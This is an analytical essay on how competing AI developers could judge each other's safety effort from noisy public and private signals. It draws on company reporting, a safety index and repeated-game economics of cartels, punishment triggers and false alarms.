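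A doubling of pace is also weak evidence that a company has decided to race. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A company could therefore speed up without changing its staff, budget or safety rules. METR did not measure safety effort, which might have grown at the same time.

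Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said confidential data in the report could speed up other developers. A rival would need much the same data to judge Anthropic's pace, so a company that shares enough for competitors to check whether it is slowing down may also help them develop faster.

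Anthropic's staff can't measure the acceleration precisely either. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

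### Job advertisements and departures

A company that puts more people on safety will often advertise for them, but the number of safety jobs advertised also depends on how fast the whole company is growing and how many people have just left. The share of advertisements that are for safety work is a better guide, although companies use "safety" for anything from filtering abusive text to research on controlling future systems. Internal transfers need no advertisement, so a rival that counted only vacancies could have missed the dozens of engineers whom Anthropic moved from capability work in 2026.

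Departures are easier to see. The safety researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left the company, including its cofounder John Schulman. Few people who resign are as explicit as Leike, and a rival that sees only a list of names cannot tell who left over safety and who left for a better offer.

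Contracts can also keep people quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred former employees from criticising the company, and those who did could lose their equity. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

A contract that stops departing researchers from criticising a firm can make their silence much less informative to a rival. Suppose a researcher who leaves a racing firm criticises it with probability 0.5, and one who leaves a restrained firm does so with probability 0.1. If the rival's belief that the firm is restrained starts at 0.7, one quiet departure should raise it to 0.81. If the contract silences nine out of ten would-be critics at either kind of firm, the same departure should raise it only to 0.71. Any criticism that does come out is still five times as probable from someone leaving a racing firm, so one critic should lower the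 belief from 0.7 to 0.32 with or without the contract.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Staff numbers leave out computing power, which AI safety researchers need for much of their work. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team led by Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Leike. It promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, which it aimed to solve within four years.

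OpenAI's promise was loosely worded. It covered 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of its total as it bought more chips. The announcement spread this amount "over the next four years" without a schedule. OpenAI also expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted computing power that the new team never used.

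*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that a safety team at OpenAI never received anything close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests for capacity beyond its quarterly budget. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had given the team a fixed amount each year, equal to 5 per cent of the company's first-year computing power, and that power had doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

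OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members, and did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike also wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. That share would fit the last of the three schedules, under which nobody could have shown before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

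In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team a large amount of computing power, put its chief scientist in charge and advertised for researchers. In December, the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. These signals all came from the decision to set up the team, which a company could do without giving the team the chips. A rival that treated them as independent would have become too confident of OpenAI's effort. The shortage of chips became public ten months after the promise, once the team had fallen apart.

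Tech Brew describes an earlier case from the same investigation. Amodei, then at OpenAI, had pushed for a charter clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that was closer to building AGI safely. When Microsoft invested in 2019, he found that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any merger with such a rival. Anyone who relied on the charter alone would have overestimated OpenAI's readiness to stop competing and help.

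### Prices

Some safety effort, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, raises the cost of each use of a model. A company that dropped such monitoring could charge less, so a price cut is some evidence of racing.

Prices are usually very weak evidence of safety effort, because they also change with efficiency, demand and investors' willingness to cover losses. A company whose monitoring adds 20 per cent to its computing costs can offset the increase by finding a way to answer each query with a sixth less computing. Suppose that racing lowers a rival's price by 10 per cent on average, and that other causes add variation with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If this variation is normally distributed, a 10 per cent cut has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of racing, which lowers the probability of restraint from 0.7 to 0.69. Even a 40 per cent cut has a ratio of 1.48, about the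 same as the fast release in the first example.

Much safety spending doesn't affect prices. A firm that maximises profit sets its price according to demand and the cost of serving one more customer. Testing a model before release costs the same however many people later use it, so it changes the firm's profit but not its best price. Rivals can therefore learn at most something about monitoring from prices, because monitoring costs more as use grows, and almost nothing about research or testing.

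### Published research

Safety papers are harder to fake than promises because a rival can read them and judge their quality. But the number a company publishes depends on its attitude to secrecy as well as its safety effort. It may hold back good safety work that reveals how a new model functions, and it may publish more when it is trying to recruit academics. The superalignment team's paper shows that researchers can publish even when they lack the computing power for their more ambitious ideas.

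Rivals can use published results for free, so one that cuts its own research after reading a safety paper may have understood the signal correctly.

Grants to outsiders are easier to confirm, because the recipient can say whether the money arrived. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created to support independent research. But a company can fund outside researchers generously and underfund its own safety teams, or do the reverse, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to internal spending.

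### Outside ratings

The most systematic public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a company questionnaire, and grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

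| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |

The index separates the top three companies clearly from the rest but is less useful for tracking changes at the top. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because a 0.03 drop in its score crossed a grade boundary. Even the larger changes need some caution, since the institute had used 35 indicators in December.

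Anthropic's score barely moved, although in February the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the main finding of the July edition was the weakening of such commitments, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The institute praised the framework's detail, but a company can write a more detailed policy while promising less.

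Regulation and openness also affect the scores. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese rules rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The reviewers do compare some written policies with what companies do. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

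A firm that has already read its rivals' system cards and policies should give the index less weight than its careful method suggests. The experts worked largely from the same documents, so a bad grade may reflect information the firm already has. Only the questionnaire answers and the experts' judgement are new to the firm.

Broader surveys have a similar weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that safety benchmarks and organisations with responsible AI policies are growing in number, but that progress is uneven and lags behind deployment. A rival can count policies and benchmarks much more easily than it can find out how many people and chips a firm devotes to them.

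### When firms try to shift each other's inferences

A firm that knows its rivals are drawing inferences can try to influence what they infer. Riordan (1985), in *Imperfect Information and Dynamic Conjectural Variations*, studied two firms that choose how much to produce without seeing each other's output or the strength of demand. Each sees only the market price, so when the price is low, it cannot be sure whether demand is weak or its rival has produced a lot.

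A simple version has two periods and no production costs. The price equals a demand level minus the two firms' total output. The firms expect a demand level of 90, and the actual level is the same in both periods. If they could see each other's output, each would produce 30, the price would be 30 and each would earn 900 per period.

Now suppose demand is in fact 90, and one firm secretly produces 33 in the first period while its rival produces 30 and expects the firm to do the same. The price falls to 27 and the firm earns 891, which is 9 less than if it had produced 30. The rival doesn't know about the extra output, so it concludes that demand is only 87 and produces 29 in the second period. The firm knows demand is 90, so it produces 30.5 and earns about 930. With a discount factor of 0.9, it has given up 9 for a later gain worth about 27.

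A rival that understands this temptation will expect the extra output and allow for it. Trying to influence each other's inferences therefore makes both firms compete harder without deceiving either. In equilibrium both produce 33 in the first period, the price is 24 and each earns 792. A firm that cut back alone would lose by it. If it went back to 30, the price would be 27, and its rival, still expecting 33, would take demand to be 93 and produce 31 in the second period.

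Whether a firm wants to look more or less careful about safety depends on whether its rival would respond to greater effort by raising or lowering its own. Take the two firms from the previous section, whose best response to a rival's effort r is 1 + 0.8r. Each makes an effort of 5 and earns 12.5. If one firm makes its effort look one unit higher than it is, and the rival discounts that increase by half, the rival raises its own effort by 0.4 and the first firm's profit rises to 14.1. The first firm would pay up to 1.6 of the next period's profit to look more careful. Where efforts are substitutes because they contribute to shared protection, a firm would rather look less careful so that its rival makes more effort.

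A rival that expects exaggeration will discount the signals, as Riordan's firms do. Both firms may then spend money on exaggerating their safety effort without fooling each other, and a firm that reported its effort accurately would seem to be making less effort than it was.

Whether this does harm depends on what it takes to change the signal. Riordan's firms can change the price only by producing more. If AI companies could look careful only by being careful, their attempts to impress each other would increase safety effort. But a company can improve many safety signals without being more careful. For example, it can move researchers from internal monitoring, which no rival sees, to work that it can publish, while its total effort stays the same. The Future of Life Institute lists ways companies could improve their scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a full safety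 framework or publicising a whistleblowing policy. These steps may do some good, but a company could take most of them without spending much more on safety.

The institute also found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI issued reassuring public messages that did not match their commercial conduct or their stance on legislation. Firms gaming their signals would be expected to do this, but the finding does not show that the companies were trying to influence competitors. The firms in Riordan's model have no audience except each other, whereas AI companies also speak to regulators, customers and possible recruits. A company that exaggerates its care to please a regulator will also mislead its rivals, whether they respond with more safety effort or less.

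The firms in Riordan's model also know exactly how output affects the price, so they can subtract the distortion. AI companies have no such formula for a blog post or a hiring announcement. A firm will overestimate its rival's effort if it allows for too little exaggeration, or mistake an honest rival for a careless one if it allows for too much.

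## Punishing a bad signal that every firm sees

A price-fixing cartel has the same problem as rivals who have agreed to go slowly. George Stigler described it in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Each member gains by secretly undercutting the agreed price, and the others see only that their own sales have fallen, which can also happen by chance. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel can survive this uncertainty if its members are willing to punish each other for bad results even when those results are due to chance.

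In their model, each firm chooses its output in secret. All the firms see the market price, which drops when they produce more but also when demand happens to be weak. They keep output low as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. If it drops below the trigger, then for a fixed number of periods they all produce as much as they would without a cartel, after which they cut back again. With a suitable trigger and a long enough price war, no firm gains by overproducing, because that would make a price war too likely.

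So nobody overproduces, and every price war starts because demand was weak. The firms know this but fight anyway, because if they didn't respond to low prices, a firm could overproduce without being punished and the agreement would collapse. In this model, occasional price wars sustain a cartel, whereas economists had until then tended to treat them as a sign that a cartel had broken down.

### The cost of false alarms

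The two firms that choose between restraint and racing can use the same scheme. Suppose neither firm sees the other's choice, but both see a public signal at the end of each period. The signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both restrain and 0.5 if one races. After a bad signal, both firms race for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a war must last at least five periods to deter racing. If wars last five periods, each firm earns a discounted average of 1.73 per period, compared with 2 if the firms could see each other's choices. They restrain for ten periods on average before a false alarm sets off five periods of racing, so they race a third of the time even though neither ever breaks the agreement. Racing forever after the first bad signal would lower each firm's discounted average to 1.53.

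The best average for any joint punishment follows from two conditions. Let p be the probability of a bad signal if both restrain and q the probability if one races. Let v be a firm's average profit under the scheme and w its average profit from the period after a bad signal onwards. Then

v = (1 − δ)2 + δ[(1 − p)v + pw].

A firm that races for one period earns 3 instead of 2 but raises the probability of a bad signal from p to q. It gains 1 − δ now, in average terms, and loses δ(q − p)(v − w) later. The mildest punishment that deters racing makes the two equal, so δ(v − w) = (1 − δ)/(q − p). Substituting this into the first equation gives

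v = 2 − p/(q − p).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, v is 1.75. The five-period war yields slightly less because it is a little longer than necessary. The method follows *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991).

The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so even very patient firms cannot avoid the loss from false alarms. Racing brings a gain of 1 and raises the probability of punishment by 0.4, so a punishment has to reduce each firm's payoff by 2.5 to cancel the gain. False alarms trigger this punishment in one restrained period in ten, which reduces each firm's payoff by 0.25 per period on average.

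Patience determines whether the firms can threaten a large enough punishment. The worst they can credibly threaten is permanent racing, which gives each a payoff of 1, so v − w can be at most 0.75. That is enough if δ is at least 0.77, compared with 0.5 when the firms could see each other's choices. For a firm that values next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's, δ reaches 0.77 only if the contest has at least an 81 per cent chance of continuing.

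### How accurate the signal must be

Restraint is worthwhile only if v is above 1, which each firm can earn by racing. For that, the likelihood ratio q/p must be greater than 2. In general, it must exceed

1 + (gain from racing alone)/(gain from mutual restraint over mutual racing).

No amount of patience helps if the ratio is below the threshold. The threshold also rises with the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 5 instead of 3, the ratio would have to exceed 4.

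The table applies this test to the fast releases and cuts in safety hiring discussed earlier. It uses the same probabilities but applies them to the two firms together, so a bad signal does not show which firm raced.

| Both firms race after | p | q | q/p | Best average profit | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal in the first example | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.75 | 0.77 |
| A fast release | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 | No restraint | – |
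| A fast release or a hiring cut | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.34 | No restraint | – |
| Both, if independent | 0.12 | 0.27 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Both, if they share a cause | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | No restraint | – |

A fast release is too common among restrained firms to serve as a trigger for punishment on its own. Punishing hiring cuts as well is worse, because it raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.18 whether or not a firm is racing. The firms do better if they punish only when both signals are bad, but even then they keep only a fifth of the gain from restraint and need a discount factor of 0.97. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's falls short of that, even if the contest is certain to continue. If a cash shortage causes both signals, the second adds no information and restraint fails again.

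If the firms had a third independent signal as informative as a fast release, and punished only when all three were bad, the best average would rise to 1.58 and the lowest δ would fall to 0.94. Three signals that do not go wrong for the same reason would be hard to find.

### Working out which firm raced

Joint punishment is wasteful because it also hits the firm that kept to the agreement. If the signal shows which firm probably raced, the firms can instead shift profit from the suspect to its rival. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives general conditions under which very patient players can get almost the full benefit of cooperation in this way. The main condition is that the signals make it possible to tell one player's breach from another's.

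Suppose each release can be traced to the firm that made it, and that a firm releases fast with probability 0.4 if it restrains and 0.6 if it races. The firms agree that whoever releases fast pays the other 5. If both restrain, the payments balance out on average, so each still earns an average of 2. Racing raises a firm's chance of paying by 0.2, which adds 1 to its expected payment and cancels the gain from racing. If refusing to pay leads to permanent racing, a firm will pay as long as its discount factor is at least 0.83. Under joint punishment, the same signal could not sustain any restraint.

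*Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) gives a more extreme example, in which firms negotiate prices privately with industrial buyers but see each other's sales, and total demand is fixed. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either gets more than 70 per cent of the market. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price raises its own chance of passing 70 per cent and lowers its rival's by the same amount. The overall chance of a war stays the same, so the threat does not deter small price cuts. Joint punishment based on sales cannot sustain any collusion in this model, however patient the firms are. Collusion works if firms that sell too much compensate those that sell too little.

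In the 1990s, makers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, tried to hold a target price. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) reports that European executives accused the American producer ADM of causing low prices, and ADM's Mark Whitacre replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was in fact overproducing. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. ADM's target for one year was 67,000 tons, and Whitacre reported sales of 68,334. The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports.

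AI companies have an advantage over the lysine producers because they can see which developer made a model, while a low market price did not show which producer was responsible. But a public safety ranking could have the flaw that Harrington and Skrzypacz describe. If it shows only how two firms compare with each other, one rises whenever the other falls. A plan to race whenever the gap between them becomes wide would then do little to discourage small cuts in effort.

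AI companies would also need a way to compensate each other. A suspected firm could share computing power or give up a release date. In the two-firm game, it could restrain for one period while the other firm races. The two would then earn 3 in total, less than the 4 from mutual restraint but more than the 2 from mutual racing.

### Reacting too quickly

When firms observe each other perfectly, responding faster makes cooperation easier, because a cheat has less time to profit. When signals are noisy, responding faster can make cooperation harder. Pearce and colleagues separated three changes that have the same effect under perfect observation: a lower interest rate, a shorter time before firms can change course, and a shorter wait for information. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate still always helps cooperation, but the other two always hurt it when the interest rate is low.

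A delay can even make the fast-release signal work, although it failed in the table. Suppose the firms learn the results for three periods at once and race forever only if all three were bad. If both restrain, this happens with probability 0.064. Racing in one of the three periods raises the probability to 0.096, which is still 1.5 times as high, but false alarms can now occur only once every three periods instead of every period. The average profit rises to 1.33, although the firms need a discount factor of about 0.99.

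The scheme works only if the firms cannot see the results as they come in. If they saw that the first result was good, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would race for the remaining two periods. AI companies see each other's releases immediately, so they could not use releases as the signal. They could use information that an outsider collects and publishes once a year.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two firms that sell identical goods and see a noisy price that depends only on total output. News arrives continuously, without sudden events. They show that as the time between decisions shrinks, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to what they would earn without any agreement. Even payments between the firms do not help, because the firms cannot tell from a single price which of them overproduced.

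The same effect appears in the two-firm game. Suppose both firms watch a measure of the industry's pace, which varies by chance and which a year of racing by one firm raises by two standard deviations. Profits are yearly rates, discounted at 10 per cent a year, and the firms race for ever if the measure passes a chosen level. With the best choice of level, each firm averages about 1.99 if they make decisions yearly, 1.93 if quarterly and 1.75 if monthly. If they decide weekly, no level sustains restraint, because a week of racing moves the measure by only 0.28 standard deviations and the firms would be deciding whether to race for ever on very little information. Restraint also fails if the firms can change course only every seven years, because a racer would profit for so long that no later punishment could deter it.

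Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend the result to partners whose hidden efforts add up to a public outcome, a setting closer to that of firms working on safety. Under mild conditions on the marginal cost of effort, partners who watch the outcome continuously and respond quickly cannot sustain more effort than each would make on its own.

Sudden bad news helps sustain restraint more than a continuous flow of information does. Suppose a serious incident happens on average once every ten years if both firms restrain and once every two years if one races. The likelihood ratio is 5 however short the periods are, and the firms can sustain an average payoff of 1.75 even if they can respond within a day. Good news, such as a breakthrough in safety research, works less well for firms that respond quickly, because they would have to punish its absence, and a breakthrough is unlikely on any given day whether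 or not a firm is racing.

Firms can therefore benefit from limiting how quickly they respond. Some cartels set strict rules about the contracts members could offer customers, which made it harder for members to change course quickly. AI companies could agree to review each other's conduct at fixed intervals and ignore minor news in between. A promise to ignore that news would not be credible, so the companies would have to be unable to act on it, or at least lose something by doing so.

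### Price wars on the railways

The best-known historical test of Green and Porter's theory concerns the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel of the 1880s that carried grain between Chicago and the east coast. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in cost and demand alone could explain the movements in prices and quantities, or whether the railways had also switched between cooperating and competing. He rejected the hypothesis of no switches.

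The switching is consistent with Green and Porter's theory but does not prove that the theory explains it. Ellison (1994) returned to the same cartel and compared their explanation with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which the railways would be most tempted to cheat when demand was high. He found some support for Green and Porter's explanation. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that unexpected changes in demand helped to explain price cuts, as the theory implies. Two factors that were not false alarms also helped to explain the cuts. These were the entry of new railways and the approach of the date when the Great Lakes would reopen to shipping.

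*The JEC Revisited* (2009) offers another explanation, which is that debt makes firms less likely to keep to an agreement. It compares the indebted railways with the express companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns. But these are only two cartels, and other differences between them could explain why only the railways' cartel broke down.

The railways also had more information than the firms in Green and Porter's model, which rely on a common price alone. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that the committee collected figures on each member's market share. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how well a cartel would do with only a noisy price.

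In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein used the documents of the American bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914, which give more direct evidence of what members knew and intended. She found that patience, information, the ability to reward and punish, and members' expectations all affected whether the cartel succeeded. These variables are central to repeated-game models, but a firm's papers can show that they mattered without showing that the firms followed a particular trigger strategy. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the same underlying conditions can lead to a great many equilibria, so it is hard to work backwards from what firms did.

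### Laboratory tests

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players saw the same noisy signal of their choices. Earnings fell as the noise increased. According to Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, the subjects generally followed a simple threshold rule based on the latest signal. To keep the signal noisy, Aoyagi and Fréchette told subjects their total earnings only at the end, whereas a firm would normally learn its profits as it went along.

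Rojas ran a similar experiment with 288 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Each played 33 rounds with the same partner, and each round had low, medium or high demand, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In one version, players learned the level of demand after each round and could work out what their partner had done. In another, players weren't told the level of demand, so low earnings could result from weak demand or a partner who had cheated. The table shows how often both players cooperated under two sets of payoffs, the second of which made cheating less attractive.

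| | Partner's choice visible | Partner's choice hidden by noise |
|---|---|---|
| First set of payoffs | 59% | 31% |
| Second set of payoffs | 71% | 41% |

Noise reduced mutual cooperation by about 30 percentage points with both sets of payoffs. The theory correctly predicts that noise makes cooperation harder, but it is much worse at predicting how much cooperation remains. The noisy signal was bad with probability 0.2 if both players cooperated and 0.8 if one cheated. With these probabilities and Rojas's average payoffs, the method above gives the lowest discount factor at which price wars can sustain cooperation as 0.78 for the first set and 0.58 for the second. The experiment was designed to simulate a discount factor of 0.75, so price wars should have sustained cooperation only with the second set. Yet players with the first set still both cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds, not much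 less often than those with the second.

Rojas concludes that permanent price wars describe the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. In the first 25 rounds with noisy signals and the second set of payoffs, both players cooperated in 73 per cent of cases before the first bad signal and 43 per cent afterwards. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because demand was low in the second round of every session, so the period before the first bad signal lasted two rounds at most. Cooperation also declined over time when players could see each other's choices. Still, the result is worrying for firms that plan a short war. In the earlier example, racing for ever after a bad signal reduced average profit from 1.73 to 1.53, and every war in it started with a false alarm.

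Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the effect of response speed. Their subjects repeatedly chose output and saw a noisy price, and the experimenters varied how long subjects had to wait before changing their output. Being able to respond quickly no longer helped players collude once monitoring was imperfect. This fits the theory's claim that noise offsets the advantage of speed, but it is weaker than Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theoretical result that collusion collapses completely when responses are very fast.

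### How safety differs from price-fixing

Cartel members and AI companies may both mistake a common shock for a rival's breach. Weak demand lowers every cartel member's sales, and a new generation of chips can speed up every developer's releases.

Punishment is much more dangerous in AI than in a price cartel. A price war costs the firms money and gives customers lower prices, and when it ends the firms can go back to where they started. AI firms that punish each other by racing expose everyone to the risk that restraint was meant to reduce. If each period of mutual racing carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a five-period punishment carries a chance of about 5 per cent, and ten such punishments together carry a chance of about 40 per cent.

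Firms also cannot undo the progress they make while racing. Each war produces more capable models and may bring the end of the contest closer, which makes the next punishment less effective. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms face the same choices after every war as they did before it.

The threat may also be hard to carry out. If both firms have been following the agreement, they both know that a bad signal is a false alarm. Both would be better off if they agreed to overlook it, especially if they consider racing dangerous. But if they expect to overlook bad signals, the threat no longer deters anyone. Cartel members can also be tempted to forgive each other, but they have only profits to lose in a price war.

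Firms could avoid this danger by choosing a punishment other than racing. In the first example, the punishment would still have to make each firm lose 2.5 after a bad signal. Firms that benefit from each other's safety research or security warnings could stop sharing them for a time, although that would also make their systems less safe. Suspending a joint commercial venture would avoid that problem, but the firms would first need a venture valuable enough that losing it would hurt.

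## When each firm sees different signals

When the members of a cartel all watch the same market price, they all know when to start a price war. Firms that rely on private signals, which economists call private monitoring, have no such shared cue. A firm that privately gets bad news has to decide whether to punish a rival that doesn't know about it.

### Why firms ignore bad private signals

Suppose each firm in the two-firm game gets a private signal of what the other did, and each signal is wrong one time in ten. The errors are independent, so a firm learns nothing about its rival's signal from its own. A bad signal is nine times as likely if the rival raced as if it restrained, which makes this signal better than any of the public ones considered so far. Each firm plans to restrain until it sees a bad signal, then race for ever. Both have a discount factor of 0.9.

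Suppose both firms restrain in the first period and one of them gets a bad signal. It knows that its rival planned to restrain, so it concludes that the signal is a false alarm. It also knows that its rival has probably seen a good signal and will restrain again. If it races from now on, as the plan requires, it averages 1.20 per period, because the rival will soon notice and retaliate. If it ignores the signal and keeps restraining, it averages 1.35, so it ignores the signal. But a rival that expects this can race without being punished and earn 3 in every period, so the plan fails.

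*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) gives the general version of this argument. The argument does not apply to public signals, because a firm that recognises a public false alarm still expects its rival to start racing and therefore races too.

The argument assumes that the firm is sure its rival restrained, that its own signal tells it nothing about what the rival saw, and that it strictly prefers peace to war. Theorists have found ways to sustain restraint by dropping one or another of these assumptions.

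### Leaving some doubt about the rival

A firm that is unsure whether its rival planned to show restraint can learn about that plan from a bad signal. In *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, Sekiguchi (1997) used this idea to show that patient firms with accurate signals can get almost the full benefit of cooperation. His proof covered only some prisoner's dilemmas. Bhaskar and Obara (2000) extended it to all prisoner's dilemmas in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*.

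In their construction, each firm chooses at random at the start between the trigger strategy and permanent racing. With a discount factor of 0.7 and signals that are wrong one time in ten, each firm picks the trigger strategy with probability 0.77, which makes the other firm indifferent between the two plans. A good signal in the first period raises a firm's belief that its rival will restrain next time to 0.87, so the firm restrains. A bad signal lowers that belief to 0.25, so the firm races. Each firm's average payoff is 1.50.

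This scheme can fail when firms are more patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, a firm prefers to restrain whenever it puts the probability that its rival will restrain above 0.38. After a long run of good signals, one bad signal lowers that probability only to 0.42, so the firm ignores the signal and the original problem returns. Bhaskar and Obara's remedy is to restart the game whenever a random public event occurs. If the event occurs in 22 per cent of periods, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the firms average 1.50 again. If signals were wrong only one time in a hundred, more frequent restarts would let them average 1.93.

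No real firm would toss a coin to set its safety policy, but it may not have to. Bhaskar and Obara point out that a firm can base its choice on a private fact about its own profits, so that the choice looks random to its rival. The scheme then relies on each firm being reasonably unsure what sort of firm its rival is. It is harder to imagine real firms using the restarts, or being unsure to about the right degree, as the scheme requires.

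Firms don't need this doubt if their errors tend to coincide. Suppose each signal is still wrong one time in ten, but half of each firm's errors occur when the other firm also errs, perhaps because both have heard the same false rumour. A firm that sees a bad signal then thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has seen one too. With a discount factor of 0.7, that is enough to make it race, so both firms can start with the plain trigger strategy and average 1.77.

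Some evidence cannot be a false alarm. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, studies two firms that each see their own noisy price, where the noise has a fixed maximum. A large enough breach pushes the price below anything an honest rival could have caused. The firm that sees this raises its own output in the next period, so the rival learns that a price war has begun. If the noise is narrow enough, the firms can keep the full monopoly profit at a discount factor of 9/17, the same as if they saw each other's output perfectly. A leaked document showing that a rival skipped a promised test might serve the same purpose, but most signals about safety effort have no such clear limit.

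### Copying, with and without generosity

Firms might prefer a simpler rule, such as starting with restraint and then copying what the rival seemed to do last. Suppose two firms do this and one misreads the other's restraint as racing. The firm that misread the signal races in the next period, the other copies it one period later, and they keep taking turns racing and restraining. A second misreading may restore mutual restraint or lead to mutual racing.

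In the long run, the two firms spend a quarter of their time in mutual restraint, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual racing. They earn 2, 1.5 and 1 on average in these phases, so they average 1.5 overall. This holds for any small error rate if both firms misread restraint and racing equally often. Rarer errors make each phase last longer but don't change its share of the time. Firms that discount the future lose less, because they start in mutual restraint. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one misreading in a hundred, they average 1.92.

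In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), George Downs and David Rocke studied arms races in which governments can misread each other's moves. The governments face the same danger as the two firms. If one government mistakes its rival's replacement of old missiles for an expansion and builds more of its own, the rival then has a real expansion to respond to.

Generous copying, which Molander (1985) and Nowak and Sigmund (1992) analysed, breaks the cycle by overlooking some bad signals at random. The share it can overlook without making racing profitable depends on the payoffs. In the two-firm game, restraint lowers a firm's own payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 2, whatever the rival does. Suppose a firm always restrains after a good signal and forgives a bad one with probability f. If the firms are very patient and signals are almost perfect, the rival loses 1 by restraining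 today but raises the chance that the firm restrains tomorrow by 1 − f, which is worth 2(1 − f). The gain equals the loss when f is 1/2, so forgiving more often would make racing profitable for the rival.

With a discount factor δ and an error rate ε, the condition becomes

2δ(1 − 2ε)(1 − f) = 1.

At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, f is 0.31. Two firms that both forgive at this rate average 1.875, compared with a long-run average of 1.5 for plain copiers.

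### Why indifference solves the problem

At exactly this rate of forgiveness, the rival earns the same whether it restrains or races, whatever either firm has seen. Ely and Välimäki (1999) built their solution to private monitoring on this property. A firm that is indifferent between restraining and racing has no reason to overlook a bad signal, and it doesn't need to guess what its rival has seen, because knowing wouldn't change what it earns.

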